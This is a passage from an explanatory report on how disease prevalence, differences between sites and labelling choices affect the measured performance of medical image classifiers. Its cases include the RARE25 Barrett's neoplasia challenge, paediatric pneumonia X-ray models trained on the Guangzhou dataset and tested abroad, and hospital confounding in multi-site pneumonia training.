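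The results are convincing for the problem posed, but the experiment drew every test set from the original data, so the images within each class stayed the same. In real hospitals, they may differ. Godau and colleagues say that they set aside changes in how a disease looks and how sites acquire their images, which is why they call the fifth step indispensable. The workflow also depends on the prevalence estimate in the first step. Slight random errors in that estimate did little harm in the experiment, but larger ones matter. If the clinic had entered a prevalence of 30% instead of 20%, the same patient's corrected probability would have been 49% instead of 36%. A ratio of 10 to 1 is also mild compared with screening programmes in which fewer than one person in a hundred has the disease.

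## Early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus: testing at the real rate of disease

In Barrett's oesophagus, long-term acid reflux changes the lining of the lower gullet and raises the risk of cancer there. Patients therefore have regular endoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat and looks for early neoplasia (early cancer, or the severely abnormal tissue that precedes it). According to RARE26's *Overview & Goals*, treatment has long-term success rates above 90% when doctors find neoplasia early, while five-year survival with advanced cancer is around 15%. Early lesions are faint and easy to overlook. HospiMedica's *Major Study Examines Endoscopies that Fail to Detect Esophageal Cancer* reports that the first endoscopy may miss nearly one in four oesophageal cancers, based on a study of 15,178 newly diagnosed Barrett's patients in Finland and Sweden.

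Software that flags suspicious images could help, but neoplasia is rare even among these patients, so most of the images it checks will be normal. RARE25, a 2025 competition run by Eindhoven University of Technology and Amsterdam University Medical Centers, tested classifiers under those conditions. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues published the results in April 2026 in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*.

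The teams received 2,937 images of Barrett's tissue without neoplasia (called normal here) and 158 with neoplasia, all from routine care at two Dutch centres. They could also use public datasets and networks already trained on other images. The organisers kept back a test set of 23,176 normal and 3,232 neoplastic images, with cases from 12 centres. Each team submitted one final program, which the organisers ran on the hidden images. Eleven teams from seven countries took part in this final phase.

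Neoplasia appears in 12% of the test images, 5% of the training images and about 1% of cases in the surveillance setting that the organisers wanted to imitate. To approximate that last rate, they resampled the test set 1,000 times and took the median score. According to RARE25's *Task & Evaluation*, each round kept every normal image and drew neoplastic ones at random, with replacement, until there was one for every 100 normal images.

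The score was the PPV at 90% sensitivity, where a classifier flags 90% of the neoplastic images. Without a fixed sensitivity, a classifier could get an excellent PPV by flagging only the most obvious tumours, which endoscopists would see anyway.

### The same false-positive rate at two prevalences

The classifier from the winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUC of 0.920 and a PPV of 0.320 at 90% sensitivity on the full test set. Its median PPV in the resampled sets was 0.035. Both calculations used the same classifier and the same normal images.

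The false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, can be calculated from the full-set figures. The classifier flagged 90% of the 3,232 neoplastic images, or 2,909. If these make up 32% of all flagged images, it must also have flagged about 6,180 normal images, which is 26.7% of all the normal images. The table applies that rate to both class ratios.

| | Full test set | 100 normal images per neoplastic one |
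|---|---|---|
| Neoplastic images | 3,232 | 232 |
| Neoplastic images flagged | 2,909 | 209 |
| Normal images flagged, of 23,176 | 6,180 | 6,180 |
| PPV | 0.320 | 0.033 |
| False alarms per true finding | 2.1 | 30 |

The recalculated 0.033 is close to the reported 0.035, which corresponds to 28 false alarms per true finding. The difference probably comes from the resampling, because each round sets its own threshold using only 232 neoplastic images. Prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the fall from 0.320.

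EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2025* (2025), the design document for the competition, gives the general formula:

PPV = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

It is often easier to think in false alarms per true finding, because the effects of prevalence and of the classifier then simply multiply:

false alarms per true finding = normal images per neoplastic image × false-positive rate / sensitivity.

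Raising the ratio of normal to neoplastic images from about 7:1 to 100:1 multiplies the false alarms per correctly detected neoplastic image by about 14. At 100:1, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of 0.9% to produce only one false alarm per correct detection. IMSY's false-positive rate was about 30 times as high.

A PPV of 0.035 is still better than chance. Flagging images at random would give a PPV of 0.0099 at this ratio, so an image flagged by the classifier is 3.5 times as likely as an average one to show neoplasia. On the full set, it is only 2.6 times as likely, even though the PPV is much higher. At this threshold, IMSY's classifier would be about 74% accurate in the resampled sets, while labelling every image non-neoplastic would be 99% accurate.

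Endoscopy classifiers are commonly tested on sets with many diseased patients. Mori (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for a rare disease*, discusses a classifier for autoimmune gastritis, an uncommon stomach inflammation, that had 90% sensitivity and 93% specificity on 90 images. About 30% of the images showed the disease, so the classifier would have a PPV of 85% on that set. At the roughly 1% prevalence that Mori gives for ordinary practice, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 11%. Mori also worries that doctors who keep seeing false alarms will start to dismiss true ones, so the sensitivity achieved in practice would fall below the classifier's own.

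Whether 28 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the doctor does after each one. Looking at a patch of tissue for a few more seconds may be worthwhile to find a cancer, but taking a biopsy every time probably isn't. RARE25 can't settle this because no doctors used the programs. There is some evidence that assistance helps. *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (Fockens, Jong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier detector from the consortium that supplied the test cases, trained on 14,046 images from 2,506 patients. General endoscopists found significantly more neoplasia with its help, although the benchmarking study used recorded material, not live examinations.

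### Internal results that looked much better

Team SAINTS held out 20% of the training images and reported 97.25% accuracy on them. Assigning every image to the majority class would have given 94.8%. The team also published a sensitivity of 65.6% and a PPV of 77.8%. From these figures, we can reconstruct the counts, as well as those at the threshold needed for 90% sensitivity.

| | Neoplastic images flagged | Normal images flagged | PPV |
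|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold giving 97.25% accuracy | 21 of 32 | 6 of 587 | 0.78 |
| Threshold giving 90% sensitivity | 29 of 32 | 297 of 587 | 0.089 |

Detecting eight more neoplastic images added 291 false alarms. The classifier easily recognised about two thirds of the lesions but barely distinguished the next few from normal tissue. Jaspers and colleagues describe the same pattern in the final test, where every team found the advanced lesions and most struggled with the subtle ones. Many of the false alarms therefore come from requiring 90% sensitivity. A lower target would sharply reduce them, but the additional lesions missed would be the subtle ones, which doctors most need help finding.

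Team AJLG_ETRI's results allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in PPV came from lower prevalence and how much from other causes. Its mean PPV at 90% sensitivity was 0.25 in cross-validation, or three false alarms per true finding. If the team calculated this at the training set's ratio of 18.6 normal images per neoplastic one, its false-positive rate was about 14.5%. At 100 to 1, the same rate would give 16 false alarms per true finding and a PPV of 0.058. No team's median PPV in the final test exceeded 0.035, so AJLG_ETRI had at least 28 false alarms per true finding. On this estimate, lower prevalence multiplied the false alarms per true finding by 5.4, and a higher false-positive rate multiplied them again by at least 1.7.

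New centres may account for some of that second factor, but so may the way the team trained its models. It decided when to stop training by the PPV at 90% sensitivity on held-out images, which turned those images into tuning data and probably made the 0.25 too high. Team Jmees-inc, which finished third, had a cross-validated AUC of 0.99 but much weaker leaderboard results. It warned that an older Barrett's dataset used in its early training might contain some of the RARE25 images, though it could not identify any duplicates for certain.

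### A fall in AUC that new centres don't fully explain

Before the final test, teams could try their programs on a hidden development set of 1,040 normal and 103 neoplastic images, drawn from the same pool of 12 centres. The program from Team UT, of the University of Tokyo, had a mean AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation but 0.771 on this set. Its PPV there was 0.0112, barely higher than it would have been if the program had flagged every image.

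Prevalence cannot explain this fall, because the AUC doesn't depend on it. Jaspers and colleagues present it as a case of domain shift, meaning a change in the images themselves. But if the program was essentially the same in the final test, the main cause can't be that the network had learned features specific to two hospitals and failed at others. The final test used those other centres too, and UT came second with an AUC of roughly 0.92, within about 0.3% of the winner's.

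Ordinary sampling error is also too small to explain the gap of about 15 points. With 103 neoplastic images, it would move an AUC by around five points in either direction if the images were independent. More likely, the development set contained unusually difficult cases, or a few patients supplied many of its images. Two other teams, sk and ReMIC, reported development AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78, which is consistent with a difficult set. UT may also have improved its program before submitting it.

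RARE25's *Task Description* warned teams that the development set was small and that its leaderboard might not reflect final performance. UT's leaderboard score was misleadingly low, and a team that trusted it might have discarded what became the second-best entry. The organisers of the 2026 edition, RARE26, say they have enlarged the development set to bring development and test results closer together.

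### Rankings and methods

The winner depended on the measure. IMSY ranked first by PPV at 90% sensitivity in 60% of the resampled sets and UT in 30%, and the figures for AUC were almost the same. By the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages PPV over all levels of sensitivity, UT ranked first in 58% of the resampled sets and team MEDAI in 40%, leaving almost none for IMSY. On the full test set, though, IMSY had the highest AUPRC, at 0.822.

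This reversal occurs because, at 100 to 1, a few normal images with very high scores can sharply reduce PPV at low sensitivity. AUPRC is therefore higher for a classifier whose most confident alarms are correct, whereas PPV at 90% sensitivity depends on how the classifier scores the faint lesions. A hospital that wants a second reader for subtle disease should care more about PPV at 90% sensitivity.

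On the full test set, the winner's PPV was 52% higher than the fifth team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth team's PPV was therefore about 0.14, compared with 0.12 for flagging images at random. To find 90% of the neoplastic images, that team's classifier had to flag roughly three quarters of the normal ones.

Most teams tried to counter the shortage of neoplastic images during training. Several showed them to the network more often or gave them more weight. AJLG_ETRI, sk and iRARE used focal loss, which reduces the influence of images that the network classifies easily. MEDAI blended pairs of images into intermediate examples. IMSY combined 40 networks, half of them pretrained on about five million general endoscopy images. It chose some of its image distortions by training on images from one centre and testing on those from the other.

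UT came second with a single small network trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and its description mentions no remedy for imbalance. This makes it hard to draw a simple lesson from the list. RARE26's *RARE25 Challenge Results* concludes that single models are no longer competitive at the top, which seems too strong given UT's result. The eleven entries also differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which choice mattered.

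Two teams recalibrated their probabilities afterwards. IMSY used the method of Godau and colleagues, with the expected ratio of 1 to 100, and MEDAI used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. Jaspers and colleagues list recalibration among the features of the top systems, but it cannot have improved those systems' results here. Neither method changes the ranking of the images when applied to a two-class classifier's final output, and all three of the competition's measures depend only on that ranking. Recalibration would matter in a hospital, which has to choose a threshold before it knows the diagnoses. RARE25 instead set the threshold using the test images' labels, so the results don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have come close to 90% sensitivity.

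None of the teams tried anomaly detection, in which a model learns only what normal tissue looks like and flags anything that looks different. Jaspers and colleagues recommend it because normal images are plentiful, and RARE26 adds some 4.8 million unlabelled images that could support it. They call the approach "prevalence-agnostic", which is true only of its training. An anomaly detector with a false-positive rate of 27% would produce as many false alarms as a classifier with the same rate.

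### What the test set leaves out

All the images came from one endoscope system, the Olympus Exera III, so the test covers new hospitals but not new equipment. Anonymisation left compression artefacts in some training images but not in the test images. These probably did little harm if they were spread evenly between the classes, but if they were more common in one class, a network could have learned to rely on them to classify images, which would not work in the test.

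The training and test sets also differ in how their images were labelled and recorded. According to EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2026* (2026), which describes the same training images, assessors labelled these by eye, while the test labels also required laboratory examination of tissue. The training images came from routine care, whereas experts in Barrett's oesophagus recorded the test images. The usual problem is the reverse, where developers train on expert images and hospitals then use the system on worse ones.

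Poor image quality can greatly affect detection. Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia*, compared the consortium's earlier detector with an improved version. On low-quality frames (for example, blurred or poorly cleaned), the old system found 61% of neoplastic images and the new one 78%. On expert videos, the new system reached 96% sensitivity and 74% specificity, and Jong and colleagues call it ready for clinical use. At 100 normal videos per neoplastic one, those rates would still mean about 27 false alarms per true finding. That is close to IMSY's figure, although the new system's developers had thousands of neoplastic training images and IMSY had 158.

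The test set also omits some hard cases. A normal image had to show no visible lesion and come from a patient whose biopsies were all negative, and a neoplastic image had to show a visible lesion. Harmless lesions that resemble cancer fit neither definition, and in practice they could cause further false alarms.

RARE25 counted images, not patients. Resampling images as if they were independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow when several come from one person, and keeping every normal image in every round leaves out the uncertainty about the false-positive rate. The organisers' 1% rate is also hard to interpret, because they justify it partly by a patient's yearly risk of developing cancer, which is not the same as the share of images that show a lesion.

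The false-alarm rate per patient could be very different from the rate per image. The unlabelled RARE26 collection averages about ten images per procedure. If a classifier flags a quarter of normal images and its errors are independent, 94% of healthy patients with ten images would have at least one false alarm. If all the errors fell on the same patients, the share would be 25%. The real figure is probably in between, and the image-level results aren't enough to narrow it down.

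## Children's pneumonia X-rays: one Chinese dataset tested in other countries

Pneumonia classifiers trained on a popular Chinese collection of children's chest X-rays do much worse in other countries, even where pneumonia is just as common in the test images. Class balance explains much less of this drop than it did in RARE25, where a lower share of diseased images explained nearly all of the fall in PPV.

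Daniel Kermany and colleagues released the collection in 2018. It has 5,856 frontal X-rays of children aged one to five from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center. Of these, 4,273 (73%) show pneumonia, a lung infection that usually appears as a white patch or haze, and 1,583 are normal. The pneumonia images include 2,780 bacterial and 1,493 viral cases. After the curators removed unreadable images, two physicians labelled the rest and a third checked the labels of the test images, according to Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian in *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models* (2024).

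The dataset became a standard training set because it is free, small enough for a single graphics card, and already divided into training and test folders. Xin, Li and Yi (2021), in *Limited generalizability of deep learning algorithm for pediatric pneumonia classification*, knew of no larger public set of children's chest X-rays. Some researchers also combine it with other sources. Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2026), in *Batch x-ray*, pair the dataset's pneumonia cases with X-rays of healthy adults.

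### A test folder unlike the training folder

In the training folder, 3,883 of 5,232 images (74%) show pneumonia, compared with 390 of 624 (62.5%) in the test folder. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, trained nine networks on the collection. The network with the highest AUC, 0.974, detected 99.6% of the pneumonia cases in the test folder but correctly classified only 62.6% of the normal images. Its overall accuracy was 86%. The same rates would have given 90% accuracy at the training folder's class balance.

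The images also differ between folders. Vangala and colleagues trained another classifier to predict which folder an image came from. Its AUC was 0.70 overall and 0.90 for normal images, compared with 0.54 for distinguishing two portions of the training folder. They also trained a classifier to predict the diagnosis from file properties alone, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 99.2% in cross-validation within the training folder but 49.6% on the test folder, about the same as guessing. Someone must have saved or processed the normal and pneumonia images in the training folder differently.

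This makes some published scores hard to interpret. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies, with accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, in which researchers pooled the folders and divided the images again. Training and test images could then share the same file signature. A network receives only pixels, but an image's original proportions and compression can leave traces in them. The experiment proves that a shortcut was available, but not that any network used it.

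Thresholds transfer badly even between these two folders. When Vangala and colleagues chose each network's threshold on held-out images from the training folder, average balanced accuracy on the test folder was 0.787. The best thresholds, which can be found only with the test labels, would have given 0.870. Setting the threshold so that the share of flagged images matched an assumed prevalence gave 0.863 without test labels, but this method requires the right prevalence. Temperature scaling lowered the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and increased it in 9 of 26 runs.

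### From Guangzhou to the United States

Xin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 90% of the training folder and used the other 10% to choose the best version. They tested it on the Guangzhou test folder and on 383 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC was 0.95 on the Guangzhou images and 0.54 on the American ones.

| | Guangzhou test folder | NIH children |
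|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 624 | 383 |
| Ages | 1 to 5, distribution unknown | 1 to 5, more than half aged 4 or 5 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 390 (62.5%) | 107 (28%) |
| Source of labels | Physicians looking at the images | Software searching radiologists' reports |
| Area in the image | Chest and upper abdomen | Varies, often with neck, skull and more of the abdomen |

(The paper gives the NIH shares as 25% positive and 65% normal, which don't match its own counts of 107 and 276.)

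A change in prevalence alone cannot produce an AUC near 0.5, because it changes only the number of pairs of sick and healthy children. If the images within each class looked as they do in Guangzhou, the sick child would still score higher in about 95% of pairs, but the actual figure was 54%. The change in class balance should also have raised accuracy slightly. In Guangzhou, the network had an accuracy of 88%, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. The same sensitivity and specificity would have given an accuracy of 89% on the NIH set.

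The labels could explain more. Xin and colleagues counted a child as positive if the software had found "pneumonia", "infiltration" or "consolidation" in the report, and the last two terms describe dense areas in the lung that can have causes other than pneumonia. Pneumonia is also hard to see on an X-ray. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) cites a comparison on 420 images from the NIH collection in which four radiologists had an average F1 score of 0.387 and a network scored 0.435.

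If the labelling errors are random, they pull the AUC towards 0.5 by a predictable amount:

observed AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of children labelled with pneumonia who are really healthy, and b is the share of those labelled normal who are really sick. The NIH team estimated that at least 90% of its labels were correct. With a true AUC of 0.95 and a tenth of the labels wrong in each group, the observed AUC would be 0.86. Even if half of the children labelled with pneumonia were healthy, it would be about 0.73. To get 0.54 from bad labels alone, a and b would have to add up to 0.91, and at 1 the labels would be worthless. So the network must have ranked these children much less well than the Guangzhou children.

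The model may have ranked the images no better than chance. Xin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.57, which looks too narrow for 107 positive and 276 negative images. The usual formula gives roughly 0.47 to 0.61, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

They also report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% on the NIH images at the "optimal diagnostic threshold", meaning the network flagged every child. This threshold can't be the best one for these images, because an AUC above 0.5 means that some threshold does better than flagging everyone. The most likely explanation is that the threshold came from the Guangzhou data and every American child scored above it.

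Xin and colleagues made heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's output. On the Guangzhou images, the heatmaps highlighted the dense areas in the lungs where a radiologist would look. On the NIH images, they highlighted the skull, the abdomen and the area between the lungs. The Guangzhou X-rays seldom include the skull, so the network may have treated bone and abdominal organs as the white patches of pneumonia. Xin and colleagues call this explanation speculation, since a heatmap doesn't show why a network responds to an area. The Guangzhou heatmaps look sensible, but they don't rule out a shortcut on those images. When Vangala and colleagues audited their own network, they found that areas outside the body accounted for an average of 34.5% of the attribution (the measured influence on the output) in images predicted as pneumonia and 17.0% in images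 predicted as normal.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. They took a network trained on 731,075 adult X-rays, retrained it on 5,641 X-rays from a private children's collection, and tested it without further training on two other collections. Its AUC was 0.89 on the private collection and 0.81 on Guangzhou's viral and normal images, but 0.52 on PediCXR, a collection from a children's hospital in Vietnam. They then added a processing step that erases printed text, increases contrast in the lungs and suppresses the rest of the image. The AUC rose by 0.10 on the Guangzhou images and 0.15 on the Vietnamese ones, but by only 0.02 on the private collection, so an internal test alone would have shown little of the step's benefit.

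Even then, the AUC in Vietnam was only 0.67. Most of the Vietnamese children were under two, whereas ages in the private collection were spread more evenly. All the sick children in the private collection had COVID-19, while those in Vietnam had several kinds of pneumonia.

### The ranking survives but the threshold fails

A later test of networks trained on Guangzhou data found better AUCs but very poor results at a fixed threshold. Nazim-E-Alam, of the American International University-Bangladesh, published it in September 2026 as *Cross-dataset transportability of pediatric chest X-ray deep learning across three countries*. PYCAD, a medical imaging software company, gives the main figures in its summary, *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*.

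Nazim-E-Alam removed exact duplicates from the Guangzhou collection, which left 5,824 images. The classifier combined three networks that each used the full X-ray and a view centred on the lungs. Its threshold was set at 0.9999728, which gave the highest specificity on Guangzhou tuning images while keeping sensitivity at 90% or above. In the internal test, the AUC was 0.976 and sensitivity at this threshold was 95.1%.

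Nazim-E-Alam then ran the frozen system on 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from the Vietnamese dataset PediCXR. The AUC was 0.798 in Bangladesh and 0.742 in Vietnam, well below the internal figure but well above chance. At the frozen threshold, sensitivity was 6.2% in Bangladesh and zero in Vietnam.

The AUC can be high while sensitivity is low because the AUC depends only on ranking. If another hospital's images lower every child's score, sick children can still score higher than healthy ones even though none reaches the threshold. An extreme threshold like 0.9999728 makes this worse. Taken as a probability, it means fewer than three errors in 100,000, a rate too low to check with 5,824 images. But a less extreme threshold, also chosen from Guangzhou data alone, raised sensitivity only to 69.0% in Bangladesh and 15.9% in Vietnam, so most of the problem in Vietnam remained.

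The network's probabilities were also wrong in Bangladesh, with an expected calibration error of 0.258. To correct them, Nazim-E-Alam fitted Platt scaling to 163 labelled X-rays, 5% of the Bangladeshi set. The table shows the results on the remaining images. The alert rate before adjustment and the last three rows were calculated from the published rates.

| Bangladesh | Frozen system | After adjustment with 163 local labels |
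|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.798 | Essentially unchanged |
| Sensitivity | 6.2% | 88.3% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 47.9% |
| Alert rate (share of X-rays flagged) | About 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Missed pneumonia cases per 100 X-rays | 68 | 9 |
| False alerts per 100 X-rays | Fewer than 1 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 32% | 77% |

After the adjustment, the system flagged 52.1% of healthy children, and these false positives made up 14.1% of all the X-rays. Healthy children were therefore about 27% of the set and children with pneumonia about 73%, the same as in Guangzhou. The difference was in the images, so correcting for prevalence would have changed almost nothing.

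The adjustment restored sensitivity but not the ability to tell sick children from healthy ones. With an AUC of about 0.8, a threshold low enough to find nearly nine in ten sick children also flags about half of the healthy ones. The 77% accuracy is only four points higher than calling every child sick would achieve. In a clinic where 10% of the children have pneumonia, the adjusted system would flag 56% of all children, and only about one in six of those flagged would have pneumonia.

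Small local samples are risky too. Nazim-E-Alam repeated the adjustment 200 times with different sets of 163 labels. Sensitivity recovered, but specificity varied widely. Retraining the last part of the network on 326 local labels gave no higher AUC than Platt scaling with the same number of labels.

It isn't clear how much of the networks' remaining ability to rank sick children above healthy ones depended on the lungs. PYCAD reports an AUC of 0.719 in Bangladesh when the networks received only the background of each image, and 0.667 when they received only its borders. Sick and healthy children there may have had their X-rays taken or processed differently, in which case 0.798 overstates how well the networks recognize pneumonia.

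The two Guangzhou-trained systems also seem to have made opposite errors. Xin and colleagues' network probably flagged every child in the NIH set, while Nazim-E-Alam's flagged almost nobody in Bangladesh. A hospital can't guard against both errors by making the threshold stricter or looser in advance. Before installing a system, it has to look at the system's scores on local patients, and preferably at those patients' diagnoses too.

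### Adult models tested on children

Developers have made few chest X-ray programs for children. Morton reports in *Can adult-based AI models apply to pediatric chest x-ray imaging?* that of more than 200 commercial products in an American College of Radiology database, 4% were approved for children, and none of those were for chest imaging. This shortage makes it tempting to use adult software on children.

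In *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Pediatric Chest Imaging*, Morcos, Yi and Jeudy (2023) ran a free model trained mainly on adults on all 5,856 Guangzhou X-rays. They counted any score above 60% as pneumonia.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3,411 | 862 | 4,273 |
| Normal | 512 | 1,071 | 1,583 |

Sensitivity is 79.8%, specificity 67.7% and accuracy 76.5%. Morcos and colleagues conclude that the model "adequately detected pneumonia". But calling every child sick would have scored 73.0%, so the accuracy figure owes a lot to the collection's high share of pneumonia. With these rates, the accuracy formula becomes

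accuracy = 0.677 + 0.122 × π.

| Share with pneumonia | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner answer | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, as in Guangzhou | 77% | 73% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% | 50% | 71% |
| 28%, as in the NIH set | 71% | 72% | 49% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 22% |

Accuracy falls by only eight points from the top row to the bottom, because sensitivity and specificity are fairly close. PPV falls much further. The model is more accurate than always choosing the more common answer only when between 29% and 77% of the children have pneumonia, and the proportion in Guangzhou is near the upper end of that range. Its balanced accuracy of 74% is a fairer measure of its performance.

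The model detected bacterial and viral pneumonia almost equally well, but class balance also misled the researchers when they compared the two. They tested the model separately on each type, both times with the same 1,583 normal images, and PPV fell to 69.9% in the viral group. Morton quotes them as describing "decreased AI performance" there. The model flagged 1,701 images in that group, and 512 of these were the same false alarms as before, so it found 1,189 of the 1,493 viral cases, or 79.6%, compared with 79.9% of the bacterial cases. PPV was lower in the viral group because just under half of the images there showed pneumonia, compared with 73% in the full set.

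Age alone doesn't seem to determine whether a model transfers. The adult-trained model had a balanced accuracy of 74% on the Guangzhou children, while Xin and colleagues' network, trained on children aged one to five, had 50% on American children of the same ages. But the adult model had the advantage of much more varied training data, and the Guangzhou labels are probably more reliable than the NIH ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of age.

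Commercial software can do better. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested a product for adults on children's X-rays and found an AUC of 0.94. Of these X-rays, 20.9% showed at least one of seven findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. This result seems to conflict with the blanket claim that models trained on adults cannot generalise safely to younger patients, which AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* attributes to a 2026 review of 203 datasets. But safety also depends on the threshold, and the Bangladeshi results show that a good AUC is little guarantee of safety.

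## Pneumonia and COVID-19 X-rays: when the rate of disease differs between hospitals

The networks trained in Guangzhou had seen X-rays from only one hospital. Training on X-rays from several hospitals can create a different problem. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital than at another, a network can score well by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from and predicting that hospital's rate of disease.

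Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether networks for reading X-rays worked on data from other hospitals.

| | NIH Clinical Center | Mount Sinai Hospital | Indiana University network |
|---|---|---|---|
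| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines and showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. Software labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reports that the software had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 91% for pneumonia on 122 hand-labelled reports. With those rates, the formula for estimating an unknown prevalence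 gives 34%, the same as the raw share, so the software's false negatives and false positives roughly cancelled out. The formula would not correct for any increase caused by the lenient definition, because the hand labels presumably followed it too.

### A pooled AUC higher than at either hospital

Zech and colleagues trained separate DenseNet-121 networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They kept each patient in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The AUCs for pneumonia were as follows:

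| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 in internal validation and 0.815 in Indiana. Its AUC was also far below 0.931 at each of the two training hospitals when the pooled test set was split by hospital.

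This is possible because the AUC measures how well a network ranks pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled set, about 92% of the patients with pneumonia were at Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it were at NIH. So in roughly 74% of all pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. The published AUCs imply that this network ranked about 98% or more of them correctly.

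Zech and colleagues also scored a trivial rule that ignores the image and gives every patient the pneumonia rate of their hospital. Its AUC on the pooled set was 0.861. For two hospitals, the AUC of such a rule is

AUC = (share of sick patients who are at the high-rate hospital + share of healthy patients who are at the low-rate hospital) / 2,

which here is (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Most of the distance between guessing and 0.931 was therefore available without any knowledge of lungs.

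Within one hospital, the local rate of pneumonia is the same for every patient, so it can't help the network rank them. The network's AUCs within NIH (0.733) and Mount Sinai (0.805) are therefore the fairer internal figures, and compared with them, its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana shows no loss of performance. Pooled training may even have helped, since the network did better in Indiana than either network trained at a single hospital. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885, so the gain could be chance.

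A network can also get some of the pooled advantage without learning the two hospitals' rates. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned them, yet its AUC was 0.862 on the pooled set, higher than at either hospital alone. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so their X-rays may look more like pneumonia.

### Why knowing the hospital helps at home and not elsewhere

The odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore add about 3.75 to the logit of every Mount Sinai X-ray relative to an NIH one. This matches the Bayes correction for prevalence, and it makes the probabilities more accurate at these two hospitals. It is of little use to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who already knows that pneumonia is common there and wants to know which patients have it.

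The adjustment has no basis in Indiana. If every X-ray there received the same adjustment, the ranking and the AUC would not change. But if some X-rays look more like Mount Sinai's than others do, perhaps in contrast or in the marker on the film, those patients rank higher for no medical reason.

The network also had a much higher rate of false alarms in Indiana than the pooled results suggest. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose a threshold that gave about 95% sensitivity. Specificity was 71% and PPV was 28% on the pooled set, compared with 23% and 1.3% in Indiana. The network found 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana but flagged about 2,900 patients without pneumonia, or 76 for each case it found. Indiana's low prevalence partly explains the lower PPV, but it can't explain the lower specificity.

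A single threshold for both training hospitals would also be unfair to NIH patients with pneumonia. The network correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of healthy patients in the pooled set, so it must have done so in at least 63% of those at NIH. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold for 95% sensitivity at NIH alone, the network ruled it out in only 23% of them. At the pooled threshold, it must therefore have missed more than 5% of the NIH cases, possibly many more.

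A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were one strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were individually sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Other clues may include subtle effects of scanner settings, image processing and file compression.

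Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a network could use the department to help predict the diagnosis.

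### Changing only the rates

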